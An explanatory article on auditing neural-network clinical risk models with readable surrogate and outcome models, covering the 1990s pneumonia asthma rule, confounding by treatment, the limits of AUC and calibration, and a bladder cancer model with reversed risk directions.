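# Using rule-based and other interpretable models to audit what neural networks have learned

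## What does it mean to audit a neural network with a simpler model?

Auditing a neural network with a simpler model means fitting a second model that a person can read in full, then checking it for patterns that make no medical or practical sense. The second model learns either from the same data as the network or from the network's predictions. Researchers do this because a network can predict well on new patients and still depend on a pattern that would be dangerous to act on. In the best-known case, from the 1990s, a rule learned from hospital records linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

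Most of these audits examine models that predict risk from tabular data. The table has one row per person and one column per input, such as age, blood pressure or a diagnosis, plus a column for the outcome. The model turns a row of inputs into a probability of that outcome. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used a table of 14,199 pneumonia patients and 46 inputs, in which 10.86% of the patients died. The goal was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the rest as outpatients. Lenders use the same kind of model to predict default, and courts use it to predict re-offending.

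### From a row of inputs to a risk

Logistic regression, the standard simple risk model, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a probability. The sum is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), where p is the probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of −2.2 to about 10%. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a patient's risk from 10% to 23%.

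Caruana and colleagues used a related but more flexible additive model, which sums one curve per input and, in their version, some terms for pairs of inputs. Its baseline risk for pneumonia patients was close to 10%. Being under 50 contributed −0.27 to the log-odds and being 86 contributed +0.35, and a doctor can look at either number and dispute it. For a patient who is average in every other respect, the first lowers the risk to about 8% and the second raises it to about 14%.

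A neural network puts one or more layers of intermediate units between the inputs and the final sum. Each unit in the first layer computes its own weighted sum of all the inputs, applies a fixed curve that flattens at both ends, and sends the result to the next layer. Training adjusts all the weights in many small steps to reduce a measure of prediction error. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained such networks on 25 inputs from a large stroke trial, with one or two layers of 8 to 32 units. These networks are tiny by current standards, but one with a single layer of 32 units still has 800 weights leading into the units, 32 leading out and 33 constants, or 865 numbers in all.

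None of the 865 parameters is a statement about patients. Age enters all 32 units, each time mixed with 24 other inputs. Because each unit applies a nonlinear function to its sum, the effect of a weight attached to age depends on the other inputs and weights. Different sets of weights can also produce the same predictions. For example, swapping two units together with their connections changes the list of weights but leaves every prediction the same.

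Running patient data through a network and examining its predictions is usually a better way to audit it than inspecting its weights. Liu and Yang had a large language model write a simple formula to imitate each of two networks, first with access to the weights and then using only queries. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' log-odds with the weights and 94.7% without them. Two small networks provide limited evidence, but there is no sign in these results that the weights held much information beyond what the predictions revealed.

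### Scores, confounding and attributions

A model with hundreds of adjustable numbers can fit chance patterns in the patients it learned from, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore fit the model on training data and score it on separate test data. The pneumonia data were split 70:30, with 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. *Ten quick tips for deep learning in biology* (Lee, Gitter and colleagues, 2022) recommends a third portion for choosing settings, so that developers use the test data only once. Liu and Yang split their data by date instead, so all their test patients entered the trial after the training patients.

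Prediction models are mostly judged by two measures, AUC and calibration. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives an example in which the ranking is correct but the predicted risks, 7% and 1%, are far too low because the observed rates are 70% and 10%.

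Both scores measure the model's predictions, not how it reached them. It reaches them through associations, which can be confounded, meaning that a third factor related to both the input and the outcome produces or distorts the link between them. In medicine, the third factor is often treatment. A risk factor can look harmless in the data if doctors treat patients who have it sooner or more aggressively, an effect called confounding by treatment. Poor care can instead make a group look high-risk. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a group has historically received poor care, an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for it, regardless of how well the group would have done with good care.

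Feature-attribution methods are the most common tools for explaining a prediction, and SHAP is the best known of them. SHAP calculates how much each input contributes to the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average risk. In an example from Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medication subtracts 1.

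We cannot conclude from the breakdown that lowering this patient's blood pressure would take 4 points off the predicted risk. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this type of reading among the errors in published work. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, add that attributions for single cases are informative only about sufficiently simple models, and that the attributions themselves give no means of checking whether the model is simple enough. An auditor also needs claims that apply beyond one patient. A readable model supplies these, for example "asthma lowers the risk of death", which a lung specialist can reject immediately.

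### Fitting the outcomes or fitting the network

The auditor can fit the readable model either to the recorded outcomes, using the same data as the network, or to the network's predictions, without using the real outcomes. The first is called an outcome model and the second a surrogate. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) calls the surrogate a mimic model and trains it to minimise the average squared difference between its scores and those of the model under audit.

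An outcome model is built without using the network. If it contains an odd association, the records probably contain it too, in a form plain enough for a simple model to pick up. The network could therefore have learned the same association, but the outcome model can't show whether it did. Many models can usually fit one dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) treats each of them as a distinct hypothesis about how the inputs relate to the outcome. Liu and Yang's four kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794, but such close scores don't show whether the four had learned the same things.

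Tan and colleagues studied a case where the answer was partly known. The Chicago Police Department released data with 16 inputs behind a score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting, and said that the score used only eight of them. An outcome model also gave weight to the other eight, which included race and sex, while the surrogate gave them no importance. An auditor with only the outcome model could have wrongly concluded that the police score depended on those inputs.

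A surrogate describes the network itself, which is what an audit should examine, and it is often the more practical choice because it requires neither outcome data nor access to the network's weights. But it is only an approximation. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) accepts a surrogate in place of the original model only if the two are highly similar, a property called fidelity. Even a high-fidelity surrogate can credit the wrong input when two inputs carry much the same information.

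*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) criticizes ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of re-offending. ProPublica's journalists had imitated the score with a linear model and found that race mattered. According to the paper, COMPAS depends nonlinearly on age, and the evidence about race disappears once the analysis accounts for this. However, Tan and colleagues also allowed for a nonlinear effect of age, and race still contributed to the score in their surrogate model.

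A surrogate also cannot show whether an association holds among real patients. The auditor needs outcomes for that, which is a good reason to fit one model to the network's predictions and another to the outcomes. Tan and colleagues use the same type of additive model for both, fit them on the same rows, and subtract one model's curve from the other's.

| Association appears in | Likely reading | Still to check |
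|---|---|---|
| Both models | The records contain it and the network depends on it | Whether the network depends on this input or on a proxy |
| Outcome model only | The network did not learn it | Whether the surrogate is too coarse to show it |
| Surrogate only | The network made an error, or learned from different data | Whether the outcome model had enough cases to detect it |

For 18- and 19-year-olds, the surrogate for COMPAS showed a low risk, while the outcome model showed about the highest. COMPAS may be wrong about teenagers, but the difference could also come from sparse data, since people aged 18 to 20 made up only 3% of the sample, or from inputs that COMPAS used and the auditors lacked. Tan and colleagues offer several such explanations and say that they cannot choose between them without further tests.

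### What an odd association can turn out to be

An implausible pattern in the readable model may be false in the data, true in the data but unsafe for the intended use, or the result of a coding error. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues contains possible examples of all three.

Its age curve drops above 100, as if centenarians were safer than 95-year-olds. Very few patients were that old, the error bars were wide, and the researchers suspected mild overfitting. An association like this is false in the data, meaning that a new sample of patients would probably not reproduce it.

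Asthmatic patients in those records, by contrast, really did die less often, so more data from the same hospitals would only confirm the pattern. The danger comes from how the prediction is used. Van Amsterdam and colleagues construct an example in which a hospital cuts back on palliative radiotherapy by reserving it for the cancer patients with the longest expected survival. Its model has correctly learned that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping. They now die even sooner, and the model still ranks patients well. The same model might do no harm if it were used only to estimate how many hospice places the region needs under existing care. An auditor therefore can't judge whether such an association is safe without knowing what the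 prediction is for.

Coding errors start in the data table. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal. No recorded value fell between 40 and 120. The researchers found this gap because the curve for heart rate looked strange. A hospital that began entering real measurements, such as 72 beats a minute, would get risk predictions from a part of the curve based on no patient data.

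Some findings are partly artefact and partly real. Blood urea nitrogen, a blood test related to kidney function, also had the value 0 for most patients, and the model gave them a lower risk. The zero is an artefact of coding, but the association with lower risk is real, probably because doctors do not order the test for patients who look well. The association should hold as long as doctors keep ordering the test in the same way.

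Sometimes the curve alone is not enough to tell which type of finding it shows. For example, predicted risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump may be in the data, because doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that it may be an artefact of the model. Fitting the model to another sample would show whether the jump persists. If it does, people who know how hospitals treated the very old in those years would need to judge whether treatment explains it.

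## What was the asthma rule, and why did it stop a neural network from being used?

In the mid-1990s, a program learned a rule from hospital records that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a low risk of dying. The doctors on the project thought this was probably true of the records, but only because hospitals treated such patients early and intensively. A neural network trained on the same task was more accurate than the program's rules, but nobody could read it to check whether it had learned the same association or others like it. The team therefore decided against using it on patients. Most of this story comes from one participant's later accounts, and the team never tested the doctors' explanation.

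### The patients and the purpose

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) report in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* that pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion. The Cost-Effective HealthCare project, a group of pneumonia specialists and machine-learning researchers in Pittsburgh, wanted to find the patients who could safely stay at home. The plan was for doctors to consult a model when they were unsure whether to admit a patient.

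The records came from a commercial database covering 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988. Trained staff had read each patient's chart and coded more than 250 findings. The team selected 14,199 adults, whose records Caruana and colleagues later reused. All had pneumonia as their main diagnosis and had come from home or a nursing home. The team excluded patients with HIV, whose pneumonia has different causes, and anyone who had been in hospital during the previous week. Clinical experts then picked the 46 variables, including asthma, that they knew or suspected were related to death.

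All of these patients were inpatients, so the data did not show how anyone fared at home. The inputs were the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some could have been recorded after treatment began. Asthma was recorded only as yes or no. A "no" meant either that the patient did not have asthma or that the chart did not mention it, and a "yes" could mean anything from well-controlled asthma to an attack in progress.

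### How the program learned its rules

In the rule-based method, a program called Rule Learner (RL) produced a large pool of candidate rules, and a second program, Optimizer (OP), then chose a subset that worked well together. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the method and gives two example rules. One predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, and the other predicts high risk for anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60.

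RL searches from general rules to specific ones. It might begin with all patients under 23 and then narrow the group by adding a condition on blood oxygen. It keeps a rule if the rule covers at least one patient whom no earlier rule covers and if its strength, called a certainty factor, exceeds a set threshold. The certainty factor depends on how many of the rule's predictions are right and wrong in the training data and on how common each outcome is. It accounts for how common each outcome is because 89% of the patients survived, so a rule that predicted survival from something medically irrelevant, such as admission on a Tuesday, would still be right about 89% of the time.

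A later version of RL used a simpler formula, given in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). When there are two possible outcomes, a rule that makes TP correct predictions and FP wrong ones has a strength of (TP + 1)/(TP + FP + 2). A rule that is right for 48 of 50 patients scores 49/52, or 0.94. A rule that covers only two patients and is right for both scores 3/4, so a perfect record on very few patients counts for less than a nearly perfect record on many.

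For the 1997 comparison, Cooper and colleagues ran RL with thresholds of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 and pooled the results, which gave 738 rules. OP then ordered the rules. It put the strongest rule first and recalculated the strength of the others, giving extra weight to the patients that the first rule had misclassified. It then added the strongest remaining rule and repeated the process. Finally, it tested the empty list, the top rule alone, the top two, and so on, and kept the set with the lowest total cost of errors on the training patients. The final sets contained between 90 and 427 rules.

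With that many rules, one patient often matches several that disagree. OP resolves this with a weighted vote, adding up the strengths of the matching rules on each side and predicting the side with the larger sum. For example, if an asthmatic patient with very low blood pressure matches two low-risk rules with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 and one high-risk rule with a strength of 0.95, OP predicts low risk, by 1.7 to 0.95. If no rule applies or the vote is tied, it predicts high risk. A rule about asthma would therefore have mattered most for patients whose other findings left the vote close.

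### Choosing safety over accuracy

Predicting high risk for a patient who would have survived wastes a hospital bed, but predicting low risk for a patient who then dies could mean that the patient dies at home. Ambrosino and colleagues therefore gave OP a ratio for how many times worse the second error was. They raised this ratio in steps from 1 to 80 and learned a new rule set at each step. The table gives four of their results on the 4,352 test patients.

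| Cost ratio | Patients called low risk | Deaths among them | Survival among them | Accuracy over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 (98.9%) | 422 | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 2,926 (67.2%) | 88 | 97.0% | 73.6% |
| 30 | 1,521 (34.9%) | 15 | 99.0% | 44.6% |
| 80 | 287 (6.6%) | 1 | 99.7% | 16.9% |

The most accurate rule set is close to useless because it calls nearly everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. Its accuracy is 89.9%, only slightly above the 89.6% that comes from calling every patient low risk. At a cost ratio of 30, accuracy drops below 50%, but 99.0% of the patients called low risk survived. The project's clinicians wanted about that level of safety, and the rule set still marked a third of patients as candidates for home treatment.

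However, all 1,521 of those patients had received hospital care. The 99.0% is therefore a survival rate with hospital treatment, while the model was meant for deciding who should go without it. Ambrosino and colleagues listed this as a limitation, and two years later Cooper and colleagues stated the formal assumption that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They noted that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would provide ideal data but would be unethical, because it would send some severely ill people home. If the doctors were right about asthma, the assumption fails for asthmatic patients.

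### How much better was the network?

The network had one layer of eight units and about 600 weights, and it took about a day to train on a workstation of the time. Its inputs were all 46 variables, including asthma. Cooper and colleagues compared it with seven other models, including the rules and a logistic regression. For each model, they took the patients it rated safest, from the safest 10% up to the safest 60%, and counted how many had died.

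The eight error rates were always within one percentage point of each other. When each model selected about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those it selected had died. At every level, the network, the logistic regression or a tree-shaped combination of logistic regressions had the lowest error. But the differences were so small that a study would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to distinguish logistic regression from any one of the other models. Caruana and colleagues put the network's AUC on these data about 0.02 above that of logistic regression.

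They also report a much wider gap, 0.86 against 0.77, on another pneumonia dataset. Those numbers match the AUCs that Cooper and colleagues published in 2005, which were 0.863 for the neural network and 0.774 for logistic regression. Their data came from 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, many of whom had stayed at home. The models predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure.

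The gap probably exaggerates how much accuracy a readable model had to lose. The same kind of logistic regression had reached an AUC of 0.829 with only 800 training patients and did worse with all 1,601, possibly because of the way it selected its variables. The rule learner reached 0.851 with 35 rules, and its difference from the network was not statistically significant. Using the rules to give doctors a model they could read would have lowered the AUC by about 0.01 on this dataset.

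### The rule and the decision

Richard Ambrosino noticed the asthma rule one night while training his rule-based model. According to Christian (2020), *The Alignment Problem*, a book based partly on interviews, Ambrosino showed the rule to Rich Caruana, who was training the neural networks, and neither could make sense of it. They took it to the next project meeting, where the doctors said it was probably a real pattern. The doctors considered asthma so serious in a pneumonia patient that they would admit the patient at once, probably to intensive care.

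Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds another reason that asthmatic patients might do well. These patients pay attention to their breathing, so they are likely to notice trouble sooner and reach a doctor earlier. Under either explanation, treatment confounds the association.

Using such a prediction to decide on admission is dangerous. A model that has learned the pattern predicts a low risk for an asthmatic patient, so the doctor sends the patient home without the care that produced the low death rate. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating its costs, by contrast, would benefit from the same prediction.

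The flaw in the rules counted against the network because, as Caruana and colleagues explain, the team assumed that the network had learned the same thing from the same patients. They say that asthma alone would not have ruled the network out, since they could think of several ways to correct it. But nobody knew what else might need correcting, and the team could use the rules to find only patterns that the rule learner had also picked up. In their example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and it would have recommended sending pregnant women home.

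The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was a single negative weight, which anyone could find and change to zero or a positive number. The network had no comparable weight to correct. Cooper and colleagues had written in 1997 that it was difficult to inspect a trained network or to add medical knowledge that the data lacked.

The worry about other patterns was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana's group fitted a readable additive model to the old data, and it also linked chest pain and heart disease to lower risk. The rule learner had found neither of these links.

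### How well documented is the story?

The association between asthma and lower mortality is better documented than the story of the rule and the rejected network. The project's papers of 1995, 1997 and 2005 do not state the asthma rule or report a decision to reject the network. The two earlier papers mention asthma only in the list of variables. The rule and the decision are known from accounts that Caruana gave or co-wrote about twenty years later.

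Those accounts agree on the substance but word the rule differently. Caruana and colleagues write it as a formula in which having asthma implies lower risk. The version in *The Alignment Problem* also includes advice to treat the patient as an outpatient. The published examples of RL's output look like neither version. They predict an outcome for patients who meet certain conditions, without comparing them to other patients. Asthmatic patients surviving more often than the rest is surprising, but a prediction that they will survive is not, since 89% of all patients survive. None of these accounts gives the number of asthmatic patients, their death rate or the strength of the rule.

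These gaps leave the size of the effect uncertain, but there is little reason to doubt that the effect was in the records. The effect appeared again in the 2015 additive model, which used the same 14,199 patients but a different method, and took age and the other inputs into account.

The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, is harder to reconcile with the story because it presents a neural network as the best of 11 models. Cooper and colleagues estimated that hospitals following the network's advice would have admitted 42.6% of the test patients instead of 59.2%. They calculated that a reduction of that size in emergency departments across the United States would save about $1.5 billion a year. They called the analysis preliminary and asked for experimental studies before anyone relied on it, so the paper does not contradict an earlier decision not to use a network on patients. But it does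 not mention that the same research programme had once considered a network too risky to use.

The data in that paper included a variable for asthma and another for a stay in intensive care because of asthma in the past year, but neither appears among the 22 variables in the 35 rules or the 102 in the logistic regression. There are several possible reasons. The training set was about a sixth the size of the older one, so a modest effect could easily have been missed. The data also included people treated at home. And because admission to intensive care for respiratory failure counted as a bad outcome, intensive treatment could not make asthma look harmless as it might have when only deaths counted.

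Some accounts present the doctors' explanation with more certainty than others. Caruana and colleagues state as fact that asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care and that the treatment was effective enough to lower their risk below average. In Caruana's 2017 account and in Christian's book, the doctors say "probably". The cautious version is closer to the evidence, because the explanation was a judgement that experienced clinicians offered at a meeting. The 46 variables could not have confirmed it, since none recorded whether a patient had been in intensive care or how long the patient had waited before seeking help. The 2005 data did include intensive care admissions and the reasons for them, which would have allowed a partial test, but the paper does not report one.

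### Was intensive care really the reason?

A selection effect could also explain the lower death rate among asthmatic patients, even if they received the same treatment as everyone else. If doctors admit asthmatic patients with mild pneumonia but send other mild cases home, the asthmatic patients in hospital will be less ill on average than the other inpatients. This can affect any dataset that contains only inpatients.

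A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. There are 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without. In each group, 600 patients have mild cases and 1% of them die, while 400 have severe cases and 20% of them die. Doctors admit all the asthmatic patients, but only the 400 severe cases and 200 of the mild ones from the other group. In the hospital records, 86 of the 1,000 asthmatic patients die (8.6%), compared with 82 of the 600 others (13.7%). Asthma appears to lower the risk of death by more than a third, although it has no effect on anyone's risk. Even if asthma raised every patient's risk by a quarter, the asthmatic inpatients would still have the lower death rate, at about 10.8%.

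The effect of selection on severity should shrink when a model also accounts for blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory results. The logistic regression and the additive model both did so, and both still linked asthma to lower risk. This is only moderate evidence against selection as the whole explanation, because the records coded unmeasured values as normal and so captured severity imperfectly. Some support for selection comes from clinical studies, in which asthmatic patients admitted with pneumonia tend to be younger than other pneumonia patients and to have less severe pneumonia when they arrive.

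Research on related illnesses suggests that the pattern is not peculiar to the 1980s records. Among patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in Connecticut, those with asthma died less often than those with no airway disease, according to Healio's *Asthma associated with lower mortality among patients hospitalized for COVID-19* (2023). They also had lower organ failure scores (a median of 0.15 against 0.32), as one would expect if they were less ill to begin with. But there was little sign that doctors had admitted them more readily, since asthma was about as common among the inpatients (11.5%) as in the state as a whole (10.5%). Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, by contrast, was more than twice as common in the hospitals as outside.

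*Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a review of Spanish data, also reports lower odds of dying from COVID-19 for patients with asthma. The odds were 27% lower among hospital patients and 22% lower when patients outside hospital were included. If admission practices produced the whole association, adding those patients should have weakened it more, although the wider pool still contains the hospital patients.

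The most useful comparison is among patients who were all already in intensive care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports on people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After adjustment for other differences, those with stable asthma had a 35% lower rate of death over 28 days than those without asthma. Because all of these patients were in intensive care, access to it cannot explain the difference, though doctors may have moved the asthmatic patients there earlier in their illness.

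By contrast, patients in the middle of an asthma attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care that patients without asthma had. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 12, but it clearly indicates higher risk. If the pneumonia records contained the same mixture, their single yes-or-no entry for asthma combined a large low-risk group with a small high-risk group, and a rule based on it would have favoured sending both groups home.

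Asthma itself might also offer some protection. Cleveland Clinic's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* suggests that the overactive inflammation of asthma could strengthen the body's defences against infection. It found an association between asthma and fewer sepsis-related deaths among American inpatients with pneumonia, urinary infections and skin infections. Including urinary and skin infections was sensible because doctors have less reason to rush asthmatic patients with those infections into intensive care. Selection could still partly explain the association, since these patients were all in hospital too.

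Together, these studies make it likely that asthmatic patients in the pneumonia records really did die less often, and unlikely that intensive care was the only reason. They do not show how asthmatic patients with pneumonia would do at home. Caruana and colleagues say that such patients have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalised, but this is a medical judgement that could not be tested with the inpatient records.

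How dangerous the rule is depends on which explanation is correct. If prompt, intensive treatment kept asthmatic patients alive, sending them home would remove that protection. If selection produced the pattern, the model would wrongly treat asthma as a sign of mild illness in an emergency department, where doctors have not yet selected anyone. The rule would be partly right only if asthma itself protects people, and even then it would be wrong for a patient having an attack.

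The team could decide what to do about asthma without confirming the doctors' explanation. The cost ratio that met the clinicians' safety target was 30, meaning that the death of one patient wrongly called low risk counted as much as 30 unnecessary admissions. With that weighting, it made sense to stop asthma from lowering anyone's predicted risk even if the doctors' explanation had been only moderately likely.

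## Why do accuracy measures miss such associations?

Accuracy measures compare a model's predictions with what happened to patients under the care they received. The test patients usually come from the same hospitals as the training patients, and doctors treated both groups the same way. If intensive treatment kept asthmatic patients in the training group alive, it did the same for those in the test group. A model that has learned that asthma lowers the risk of death will then score slightly better than one that has not, even though acting on the association could kill people.

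### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's test data contain 5,000 pneumonia patients, 500 of them with asthma. Without intensive care, 20% of the asthmatic patients would die, but the hospital gives all of them intensive care, and 6% die. The other 4,500 patients get ordinary care, and 11% die.

A model trained on earlier patients from this hospital predicts a risk of 6% for asthmatic patients and 11% for the rest. It is perfectly calibrated on the test data, in which 30 asthmatic patients and 495 others die. But if the hospital relies on the 6% prediction and sends the asthmatic patients home, about 100 of them will die instead of 30.

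The AUC gives no warning either. The table compares three models that use asthma as their only input.

| Model | Predicted risk with asthma | Predicted risk without asthma | AUC on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers risk | 6% | 11% | 0.524 |
| Asthma makes no difference | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.500 |
| Asthma raises risk | 20% | 11% | 0.476 |

The model in the last row gives asthmatic patients the risk they would face without intensive care. It is the safest of the three for deciding whom to send home, but its AUC is worse than chance. A developer who chose by AUC would pick the most dangerous model. The differences in AUC are small because only a tenth of the patients have asthma, and they would be easy to overlook in a model with dozens of inputs.

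Testing the model on later patients, or in another hospital, helps only if doctors there treat asthma differently. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) make this point in *From algorithms to action* about prospective validation, the gold standard for measuring accuracy. Researchers follow a new group of patients under a protocol fixed in advance and compare the predictions with the outcomes. A harmful model can pass this test as long as doctors treat patients as they did before.

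Obstetricians call a milder form of this problem the treatment paradox. *External validation of QUiPP App in three independent European cohorts*, a test of an app that predicts premature birth, gives the example of a short cervix. A short cervix strongly predicts premature birth, so doctors may respond with progesterone, which lowers the risk and makes the short cervix look like a weaker predictor than it is. If the doctors in the pneumonia project were right, treatment lowered the risk for patients with asthma so much that the association changed direction.

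### Risk under present care and risk without it

The 6% and the 20% in the example are both correct, but they are different probabilities. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) define them formally in *Prediction meets causal inference*. For a patient with characteristics X, the risk under present care is P(T ≤ t | X), where T is the time until the event, such as death, and t is the end of the period of interest. This risk is not adjusted for the treatment that some patients will start during that period. The untreated risk is P(T^(v=∞) ≤ t | X), where v is the time at which treatment starts, and v = ∞ means that it never starts.

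The two risks can differ widely. The same paper estimates both for 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients, with death as the event and a kidney transplant as the treatment. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, the ten-year risk of death was about 43% if transplants remained as available as in recent years. Without transplants it was 59–62%, depending on the estimation method. At 70 the gap was smaller, because fewer patients of that age receive a transplant.

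The risk a user needs depends on whether the prediction will change the treatment. Caruana's insurer, estimating costs, needs the risk under present care. If the hospital keeps treating asthmatic patients intensively, 30 of the 500 (6%) will die, and an insurer that assumed 20% would budget for 100 deaths. Triage staff use the prediction to decide who gets intensive care, so they need the risk without it. If the insurer started using the 6% to refuse payment for intensive care, it would make the same mistake as triage staff who used that figure to withhold it.

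Several models in use blur this distinction. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) discuss some of them in *The risks of risk assessment*. British general practitioners use QRISK3, which predicts heart attacks and strokes over ten years, to decide who should take statins. Its developers did not account for people in their data who started statins during those ten years. A person can therefore appear at low risk because similar people later took the drug, and the model may underestimate the risk of someone who never takes it.

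The New Zealand PREDICT model includes blood pressure medication as an input, and the direction of its association with predicted risk is misleading. For a woman who smokes and takes the medication, with a systolic pressure of 120 and a cholesterol ratio of 1.1, the model predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%. This is probably because doctors had prescribed the drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, so it would be a bad mistake to conclude that she should stop taking them.

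Developers still often recommend their models for treatment decisions. In a review of Covid-19 prediction models, 64% of the papers did so, according to slides from a seminar at ViCBiostat, an Australian biostatistics centre.

An obvious remedy is to predict the untreated risk, or more generally the risk under each treatment the doctor is considering. Researchers call this prediction under intervention. It is harder than ordinary prediction because the records must contain the factors that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcome, as well as some untreated patients of every relevant kind. The hospital in the example has no records of untreated asthmatics because it gave all of them intensive care. No method could recover the 20% from its records alone, however many patients they covered.

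Some researchers therefore take the effect of treatment from other sources. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) describes a method that uses clinical trial results to correct a risk model for the effects of treatments that patients started later. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applies prediction under intervention to the records of 4 million people in the UK. One of its models for blood pressure treatment gave inconsistent risks when people returned for further visits. Another removed the inconsistency and still ranked patients well. This is encouraging, but although the ranking can be checked against existing data, the estimates of untreated risk still depend on causal assumptions.

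Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, respond to an article that called any non-causal prediction model potentially futile or harmful. They argue that this is overstated because such models are meant to estimate the probability of an outcome, and their inputs need not cause it. This seems right for telling patients what to expect or for planning services. The argument is weaker when a low predicted risk becomes the reason to withhold treatment.

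### What happens to accuracy after deployment

A hospital could keep measuring accuracy after it starts using the model. In the worked example, this would reveal the problem, but only after patients had died. When the asthmatic patients stay at home, the model's AUC falls from 0.524 to 0.461, and 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 6% die.

Other harmful models would pass, including van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy model, because the patients who lost treatment already had the worst predictions. In simulations with one yes-or-no input, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 after deployment.

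A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose a clinic that has never offered preventive treatment begins to treat the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack. If the treatment works, it prevents many of those heart attacks, so the model's risk ranking matches the outcomes less well and its AUC falls. A clinic that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it, even though patients were doing better because of it.

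Calibration has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it has not changed outcomes. Either each group of patients receives the same treatment as before, or the treatment has changed only for groups in which it has no effect. In the worked example, the 6% could stay correct after the asthmatic patients went home only if intensive care had not helped them. The proof covers a simple setting, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, but the reason applies more generally, since a useful model changes what happens to patients and so makes some of its predictions wrong.

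The most direct test is a trial that measures patients' outcomes instead of the model's accuracy. Researchers randomly choose which groups of clinicians get access to the model, then compare outcomes for patients treated by clinicians with and without access. Such trials are slow and expensive, so it is worth looking for dangerous associations beforehand.

### A bladder cancer model with the directions reversed

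Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, examined a model that predicted a lower risk of recurrence for many patients with more advanced bladder cancer. The data came from BOXIT, a trial that enrolled 472 patients at 51 British sites between 2007 and 2012. None of their tumours had grown into the bladder muscle. The researchers left out 37 patients who had no recurrence but less than two years of follow-up. Of the remaining 435 patients, 153 (35.2%) had a recurrence.

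The model had 18 inputs and used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The researchers repeatedly trained it on four fifths of the patients and tested it on the rest, which gave 50 versions. They then checked each version with a direction test. For seven of the inputs, established risk systems imply that a worse value should not lower the risk. The test changes one of these inputs for one patient to the next-worse value in the data and leaves everything else unchanged. If the predicted risk falls, the model has failed for that patient and input.

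The table gives the average results over the 50 versions. The last column is the correlation between an input's value and its SHAP contribution, which should be positive if worse values push the prediction up.

| Input made worse | Tests in which predicted risk fell | Largest fall, in percentage points | Correlation with SHAP contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 | −0.66 |
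| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 | −0.85 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 | −0.78 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 | +0.34 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 | +0.87 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 | +0.84 |
| Earlier recurrence rate | 7.6% | 10.8 | +0.78 |

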